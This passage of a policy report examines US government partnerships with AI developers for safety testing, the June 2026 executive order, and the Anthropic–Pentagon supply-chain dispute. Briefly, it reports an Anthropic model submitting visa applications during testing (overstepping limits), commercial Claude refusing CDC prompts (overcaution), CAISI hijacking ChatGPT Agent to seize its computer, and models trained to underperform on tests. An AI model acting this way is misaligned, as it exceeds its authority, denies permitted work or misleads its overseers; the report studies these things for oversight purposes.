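| Strategic partnership project | The outside party | Usually the outside party, with a government licence | The outside party can usually keep its data private | Usually on 30 days' notice, with costs paid to date |

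These are the usual terms, but individual agreements vary. For a safety test, the rules on publication matter more than those on patents, because a score or a list of weaknesses is rarely an invention. If officials classify the results, the partners cannot publish them under any of the four kinds of agreement.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased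 models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers can find out how much it could reveal about them only by questioning a version that doesn't refuse. The results show what someone could learn from the model by getting past its safeguards or stealing its weights.

Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through an interagency group of experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. This helps CAISI, a small office, because it can borrow a weapons specialist for a test without hiring one. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

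One result of this access was a security repair to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown flaws in the product. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI's testers combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is the clearest public example of a CAISI test making a product safer.

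### Two published tests

In December 2024, the American and British AI institutes published a joint test of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. The American testers gave it 40 cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). It solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

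A gap of four challenges is weak evidence that o1 was better. If o1 and the best older model were equally good, each challenge that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and all four would go to o1 one time in 16. The challenges were also public, so their solutions could have been in a model's training data. Outsiders can raise these objections only because the institutes published the number of challenges and their source.

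DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, addresses the second problem by using new questions that Scale does not share with developers. Scale and CAISI announced their CRADA in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then put together questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and managing information, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

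Scale's finding that models ignored the balance of risk and benefit is more useful to developers than the accuracy scores, because it shows them what they could train models to do better.

The scores are a poor measure of uplift, which Scale also wanted to study. A model that answers half the questions correctly might add nothing to what a novice could find online, or it might supply the one step the novice was missing. To measure uplift, testers would have to compare novices with and without the model, as Anthropic did in its biological weapons trial.

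Scale also has a commercial interest in the method. Its policy head told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. DualChem took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership to publication. At that rate, four more tests built one after another would take more than six years, though several teams could work at once and later tests should go faster. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST is also building tests on unseen material and supplies its own exclusive data for grading models.

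### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route to testing models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building has strong enough cyber capabilities to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether the model qualifies.

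If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen with the government's help, that get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order counts the 30 days back from this early release, although press accounts often count them back from the public release. The government could therefore finish its review well before the public can use the model.

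This procedure would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills. CAISI's agreements can cover such a model, so the order does not make them redundant.

Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, according to TechTarget. Horizon cites reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pushed for a voluntary framework and that David Sacks, a technology investor and outside adviser to Trump, intervened to delay an earlier version.

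The final order expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. It is harder to determine whether companies feel free to refuse to take part. TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but backed by significant institutions. The law firm also calls it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing, which overlooks the evaluations CAISI had already done.

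The White House still does not appear to have published the voluntary framework. On 3 August it announced that the framework was final but withheld the measures it would use and the date when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but the public cannot check whether the review led OpenAI to change anything.

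### Should an intelligence agency do the evaluating?

The NSA is well qualified to judge AI models' hacking skills. It has one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber specialists, and it knows attack methods that no civilian tester could put in a benchmark. The agency could test whether a model can find flaws that it knows about but the public doesn't, whereas a public test might show only that the model can exploit old, well-documented flaws.

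The NSA also collects intelligence by hacking foreign computer systems, so a model that finds software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. When testing reveals a new flaw, the agency may want to keep it for its own use, while the software's maker and customers would want it fixed. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but a company with many foreign customers could still find it awkward to give a spy agency its unreleased models.

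CAISI would be an easier partner for such a company, and it can work on chemistry and biology as well as hacking. But under the order, NIST is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework. CAISI's small budget and repeated changes of director also make it hard to give the centre more work quickly. Its civilian status is less of an advantage if its staff report informally to the White House.

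In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects more to the NSA's dual role than to the choice of the NSA. The agency's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and there is no public rule for who should get it.

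Her proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already funds several of them. The centres would probably catch technical errors but might be slower to challenge a threshold the Pentagon wanted. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days.

The Energy Department's laboratories are another candidate to run nuclear, chemical and biological tests. In mid-2025, Kratsios named the department, along with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as a possible place for that work. Dividing the work by subject would make sense. The NSA could run the classified cyber tests, the laboratories could run the nuclear ones, and CAISI could run the unclassified tests and publish what it can. President Biden's memorandum divided the work in a similar way.

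### Partnerships to secure frontier models

Agencies and companies can also work together to protect models from theft, which testing does not prevent. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. No agency appears to have announced a partnership under this section, though some of the work would normally be secret.

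The joint work could include security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", according to the White House, and technical help of the kind defence contractors receive. The NSA's AI security centre could build on existing work, because it is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already helps protect defence firms from foreign hackers.

Distillation is a good example of why both sides are needed. A company might notice thousands of accounts that seem to be distilling its model, but not know who is behind them. The NSA might recognise some of the network addresses from its work on a foreign intelligence service. If the agency can share that without exposing its sources, the company can close the accounts and look for others like them.

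Government help with vetting companies' staff is more delicate. The government has information about foreign agents that employers can't get, but many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. An intelligence warning about one of them might be wrong, and the company could not check it. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no procedure for employees to challenge such a warning.

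Section 4(c) gives no role to CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick has designated as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. A company might therefore hear from CAISI about testing, the NSA about theft and the Energy Department about nuclear risks. Trump told agencies to coordinate these approaches only "when practicable".

Officials have been less consistent about whether companies must share information on security incidents. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The Super Intelligence Force then said that reporting such incidents was a national security obligation, not voluntary, but named no penalty for failing to report, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). MeriTalk's *AI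 Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, wants government to be "the cop on the beat".

By November the emphasis had changed. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Force officials had asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for 12 months so that companies would report more cyber incidents. Companies are more likely to admit to an incident if they don't expect punishment. But limits on liability could also protect a careless company, and the people it harmed might have no other way to hold it to account.

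### OpenAI and Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory have worked together on testing AI models and using them for ordinary scientific work. In July 2024, they announced a study of how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could process images and speech as well as text, might help people in a biology laboratory. Experts and novices were to carry out harmless procedures such as growing cells and putting new genetic material into an organism.

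Most earlier tests had asked a model written questions. In a laboratory, a novice can show the model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. That kind of help may matter more than textbook facts, because much laboratory skill is hard to write down. OpenAI and Los Alamos do not appear to have published the study's full results, so it isn't clear how much the model helped.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The main purpose was to use AI for science and national security, but the arrangement also gave weapons specialists long experience with a frontier model in a secure setting. They may notice failures that a short test would miss, though they may also come to depend on the model for their research, which would make their laboratories less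 suited to evaluating it.

### AI Forge

In AI Forge, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, work with CAISI on problems that no existing test or safeguard solves. Frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to choose 15 research challenges, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). They fall into three areas:

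- **Interpretability:** helping people to understand why a system behaves as it does, including in the middle of an operation.
- **Control:** finding strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and preparing ways for people to keep control of more capable ones.
- **Adversarial robustness:** building systems that keep working when an intelligent opponent attacks them.

Universities are to lead the projects. A forum of universities, companies and agencies, run by a nonprofit, will fund and guide them. The companies are to offer models and computing power that few universities can afford. The partners plan to revisit the list of challenges every six months, which is unusually quick for academic research but probably necessary in this field.

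DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. That is more convincing for a battlefield system under electronic attack than for control in general, because after the incidents of 2026, frontier companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their agents within limits. University teams could still help by publishing methods that every company can use and by checking companies' claims about their own systems.

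AI Forge is the closest of these arrangements to pure safety research, but it is too early to judge the research. In June, DARPA was still asking universities to describe what they could do, and the forum was due to start that summer.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is much larger, but most of it is not safety research. Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes a $5 billion programme in which the two weapons laboratories lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Using a model to design a better fuel rod, for example, does not show whether the model is safe.

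A week after the launch, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas. It wanted long-term collaborations to speed up nuclear weapons development and strengthen non-proliferation. It also hoped for "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. Such models might need safety research if they could change in ways their operators did not expect.

Some Genesis work could help with safety indirectly. NNSA asked about developing and running AI on classified systems, and a computer built for weapons physics could also run AI tests with secret questions. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science signed a memorandum in August 2026 on AI work under the mission. The agreement might lead evaluators and laboratory scientists to work together more closely. But the $5 billion shouldn't be counted as government spending on AI safety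 unless a project's budget shows that it pays for testing, security or control.

### The dispute over access for the UK institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first, although American organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

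Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico, "they're American companies," and said the government had followed the same policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had no reply before publication.

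The British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its public release earlier in September. This could still fit the official's account if American testers had already finished with it. A policy of testing in the United States *first* would leave time for British tests unless a company released its model as soon as the American tests ended.

Letting the US government go first reduces the number of people who can leak or steal an unreleased model and gives American agencies time to repair their own systems. The Commerce Department had already gone further by using export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, Horizon reported in June. UK officials told the Financial Times that the Mythos decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

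The restriction also has a drawback for the United States, because the better-funded British institute might find a dangerous ability that American testers missed. If the British see a model only after release, users may find that ability first.

### What can outsiders verify?

The public can read the executive order, the incident practices and the main DualChem findings, but can't see the voluntary review framework or the NSA's threshold, or find out which companies have submitted models. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is self-reported, and the public can read reports on only some of them.

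Some of this secrecy is clearly necessary. If the NSA published its benchmark, hackers could learn which flaws it considers important, and developers could train models to do badly on the test while keeping the same skills. Companies are also more willing to share an unreleased model, especially one without safeguards, if they trust the government to keep its details from competitors.

But secrecy also makes bad tests harder to spot. Readers can see the weaknesses of the o1 comparison because the institutes published its size and method. A classified test could be just as small without anyone outside the agency knowing. Political pressure would be hard to detect too, since outsiders couldn't compare an official's reassuring summary with the evidence. And a company can tell its customers that it took part in a government review without saying how the model performed.

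The AP story in La Nación compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. The comparison fits publishing test results better than publishing test methods. Carmakers that know how a crash test works usually still have to build a stronger car to pass it, but an AI developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer or refuse them without making it any safer.

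The government could therefore publish much more about its tests without releasing the questions. For each evaluation, it could list the model, the date, the subject and the number of tasks, and say whether the developer had fixed the problems testers found. It could delay publication until the fixes were in place, since describing an unrepaired flaw might help an attacker. There is precedent for a time limit on secrecy, since CRADAs already allow partners to keep some results confidential for up to five years. If even a summary would reveal too much, security-cleared reviewers from outside the testing agency could read the full results and report publicly on whether the tests were sound.

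## What happens when a company and the government fall out?

In February 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude ended with President Trump ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Within days, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, although the dispute was not about the nuclear classifier the agency had built with the company.

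### The demand for "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

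The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

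Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract wording from December to March. Both sides also argued their case in public. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

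### The orders and the two designations

Trump posted his order on social media about an hour before the deadline. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and banned all companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban.

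Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Salem quotes him as saying that the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Altman added that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. So the Pentagon could apparently accept conditions on the same two subjects if they matched its existing rules. Amodei wanted more because he thought existing law had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible.

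Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. Hegseth had used two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, has a similar purpose but different wording. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment calls it rarely used and says the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

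### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

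The practical worry was delay. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to an exclusion. Salem relays a Washington Post account of the two sides debating whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A commander would have only minutes to respond, so having to call first could be disastrous even if Anthropic always said yes.

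Michael also argued that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. His reasoning was that nobody can fully predict an AI model's behaviour, so a supplier that objected to a mission might deliver a new version with hidden changes. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive at a hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

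The argument about military command is a good reason to buy from another company, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation the executive asked about. The government also stopped defending Michael's early claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it.

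### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Anthropic knows how its models fail. The company's testing had convinced him that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, where a single mistake could be grave. He also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two exclusions.

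Anthropic also argued that the exclusions gave it no power over operations. They were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or of knowing whether the Pentagon kept them. This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic could shut off its model remotely. It is less convincing on who should decide how the military uses AI, because a Pentagon that honours its contracts would still have to give up uses that Congress allows. The company's argument that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also strongest for current models. If a later Claude could identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, Anthropic would need a different reason to exclude those weapons.

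Judge Lin found that by the end of the negotiations Anthropic was insisting on only two limits. Neither would stop an engineer from using Claude to help design a missile that a person fires. In November, Michael described much broader exclusions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If that were true, many defence contractors would have little use for Claude.

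### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to challenge the two designations in different courts because cases under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Its challenge to the section 3252 designation and to Trump's order went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

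Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, so defence contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers secret sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.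 Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude's restrictions were a security risk and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

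The different results partly reflect the wording of the two laws. Section 4713 covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a restriction can be a supply chain risk regardless of the company's motives, even if the company announces it openly and sincerely believes it makes the model safer.

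The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Lin was also judging the wider ban, which the government could not defend, and the posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower decision about what the Pentagon buys, and judges usually give officials more freedom in such decisions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does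 not appear to have announced a decision.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to do this, but the forecast also depends on how many similar rulings it let stand. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk to the Pentagon.

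### The effect on nuclear safety work

The Energy Department announced a review of contracts in March, but the court record shows that NNSA also told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. The three weapons laboratories get much of their money from NNSA, so the pause probably applied to some of their projects too. Agencies normally issue stop-work orders under a contract, which suggests that at least part of the work with Anthropic was not purely voluntary.

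Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced that the joint work resumed, or that NNSA moved it to another company. Lin's March injunction removed the legal basis for the pause, and in August she found that the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, was among the agencies that unlawfully cut ties with Anthropic. But she didn't order any agency to restart a project. The designation the D.C. Circuit upheld concerns Pentagon procurement, so it should not prevent NNSA from testing Claude. NNSA may have resumed the work quietly, or its officials may have decided that working with a company the president had denounced was too risky.

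The classifier could keep running without NNSA because it is Anthropic's software and monitors conversations on the company's own service, but it would gradually become less reliable. If users found new ways to disguise questions about weapons, Anthropic's engineers would have no government specialist to confirm which ones mattered. They would also have to decide for themselves whether a more capable model needed new warning signs.

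Red teaming depends even more on cooperation, because Anthropic had left the nuclear tests to NNSA. On 7 April 2026, about five weeks after the stop-work orders, Anthropic announced its Mythos model. If the pause was still in force, NNSA's specialists may have been unable to test Mythos before other organisations began using it. The government could have arranged a separate test, but nobody has published one.

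Some government testing of Anthropic's models continued. In September, the White House reportedly asked that American authorities test new models before the British institute did. This suggests that the government valued early access, even while the Pentagon still called the company a risk.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and offered national security customers free help securing important software. News reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model by about mid-April. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was using Anthropic's newest model for security while the department's leaders argued in court that the company was a threat.

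In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. Judge Lin saw the collaboration as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would poison its software. The government could reply that Anthropic's exclusions matter for weapons and surveillance but hardly affect the search for flaws in code. That would explain why the NSA could use Mythos while weapons contractors could not use Claude. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a hidden change to a cybersecurity tool could do enormous damage.

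It is unclear how much of its access to Mythos the NSA has kept. Michael said in November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, but that doesn't rule out cyber defence.

### What NSPM-11 means for safety conditions

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while Lin's injunction was in force. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as an invitation to every American AI company except Anthropic. Section 2(c) bans outside interference with AI systems, including any capability to prevent the use of a system that people depend on for their missions. Agencies are to enforce the ban "through contractual clauses or other means".

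A remote off switch would clearly break this rule, and a company-run filter that blocks dangerous requests might too. Claude Gov's weaker monitor seems compatible with the rule. It gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't stop the model from answering, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Refusals that a company trains into its model are harder to classify. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If a company discloses such refusals before the sale and the agency accepts them, they are an ordinary product limitation. But an officer who first encounters one during an operation might reasonably say that the company had degraded the system.

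A written exclusion like Anthropic's gives the company no technical control, so it might not count as a "capability". The Pentagon would probably disagree, since Michael's memorandum on the designation called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto". A company would be safer offering a condition that repeats existing law, as OpenAI's apparently does, but that condition would add little protection if the law is out of date.

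Section 3(b) enforces the ban by ordering contracts to be ended over a "pattern of conduct". According to the White House text, a company must have shown the pattern "repeatedly", and the order also covers subcontractors. Trump did not define a pattern, so an agency might treat one refusal in a long negotiation as a single disagreement or as months of misconduct, and a company can't easily know which before it refuses.

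Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires it, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements" and sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Under a waiver, NNSA could keep testing the models of a company that had lost its other contracts. However, a one-year waiver would have expired just as NNSA and Anthropic moved from red teaming to the classifier, and the memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

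The risk of losing contracts could also make companies say less about safety. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Anthropic was large enough to refuse the Pentagon and still list its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on defence work might drop a safety condition it believed in, or never propose one.

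### Could testing be separate from procurement?

Existing law allows much of this separation. CAISI's testing agreements involve no purchase, and section 3(b) applies to contracts, so an agency could argue that a free testing agreement needs no waiver. But a free agreement would not have been enough in February 2026, when Trump told agencies to stop "all use" of Anthropic's technology, because testing a model requires using it.

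A more secure arrangement would need an explicit exemption for safety testing. The president could include it in any future order to stop using a company's products, or Congress could write it into the supply chain laws. Agencies could also fund testing separately and put someone other than the purchasing officials in charge of it. Either the exemption or this separation would have made it easier for NNSA to continue testing while the Pentagon replaced Claude in its own systems.

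The exemption would be easier to defend for red teaming than for joint work on safeguards, because red teaming in a closed environment requires little trust in the company. The classifier, by contrast, depended on NNSA sharing its list of warning signs, and an official who sincerely believed the company was hostile would not want to update that list.

The Pentagon might accept an exemption for red teaming because it would still control what it buys, and because it needs to test a supplier's models more when it distrusts the supplier. The waivers in section 3(b) suggest that the White House already accepts part of this argument. But the government would lose some leverage, because a threat to cut a company off from every agency is more powerful without exceptions, and Trump and Hegseth chose the broadest threat they could make.

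Anthropic would probably welcome continued testing, since it kept briefing agencies on Mythos during the lawsuits, but its lawyers might be more cautious. Two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models helped to justify the designation, so if a company volunteered for a test and it showed unpredictable behaviour, the results could become evidence against the company. A company in that position might stop lending the government versions of its models with the safeguards removed.

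The two sides could agree in advance on how the government may use the results. A reasonable rule would let officials use a bad result to demand repairs or reject that model, but not exclude the company from unrelated work. The Pentagon would want an exception for deliberate sabotage, and Anthropic would want an independent reviewer to decide whether sabotage had occurred. That would require the Pentagon to give up more control than it did in the 2026 dispute, when Michael both negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment.

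## Should companies and nuclear or defence institutions commit to long-term joint research?

The argument for long-term joint research has three premises: judging some AI risks requires classified knowledge; only AI companies have the newest models and the skill to change them; and clearances, secure computers and trust take a long time to establish. If all three are true, a lasting programme should achieve more than a series of one-off tests. Anthropic, DARPA and the people behind an earlier nuclear computing programme have each made part of this argument.

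### How good are the premises?

Anthropic makes the first argument about nuclear weapons, saying that a company working alone has trouble assessing the risk because much of the relevant information is sensitive. The argument is convincing for nuclear weapons and partly true of hacking, since the NSA knows about software flaws that the public doesn't. It is much less true of research on control. An engineer studying whether an AI agent will switch off its own monitoring needs the agent and a safe place to run it, but usually doesn't need sensitive information.

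The second premise appears in DARPA's case for AI Forge. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, argues that companies have the large models and computing power, universities do the deep research, and some important work is difficult for either to do alone. Agencies can avoid part of their dependence on companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On a capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, scored 153.4. An agency willing to use a Chinese model could therefore study new safeguards on one only somewhat behind the best. But it would still need Anthropic's help to repair a flaw in Claude, or OpenAI's to repair one in ChatGPT.

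On the third premise, Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of building the classifier was getting a security agency and a private company to work together when each had information it couldn't share. Yet red teaming started only two months after the formal partnership began, probably because Amazon could already provide a Top Secret environment. Work can start quickly when the facilities already exist, which is a good reason to maintain them between projects.

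The premises strongly support keeping cleared staff, secure computers and secret test questions for many years. They give less support to a long commitment to one company, because a permanent team could test whichever models matter most at the time.

There is also little evidence on whether lasting programmes achieve more. NNSA's specialists wrote their list of warning signs after a year of red teaming, so a single short test would probably not have led to the classifier. But CAISI needed only an ordinary testing agreement to find flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI quickly fixed. Long projects may be better for building new safeguards, while short tests can be enough to find flaws that a company already knows how to fix.

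### Can a 16-month project keep up?

NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic announced the classifier about 16 months later, in August 2025. Models improved quickly during that time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Sixteen months is about 70 weeks, so at that pace:

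70 weeks ÷ 7 weeks per lead = 10 changes of leader

The real number during the NNSA project was probably slightly lower, because three of the longest leads fell within it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after another for a total of 278 days, more than half of the 16 months. Even so, Epoch's list of the longest leads implies that the top model changed at least seven times.

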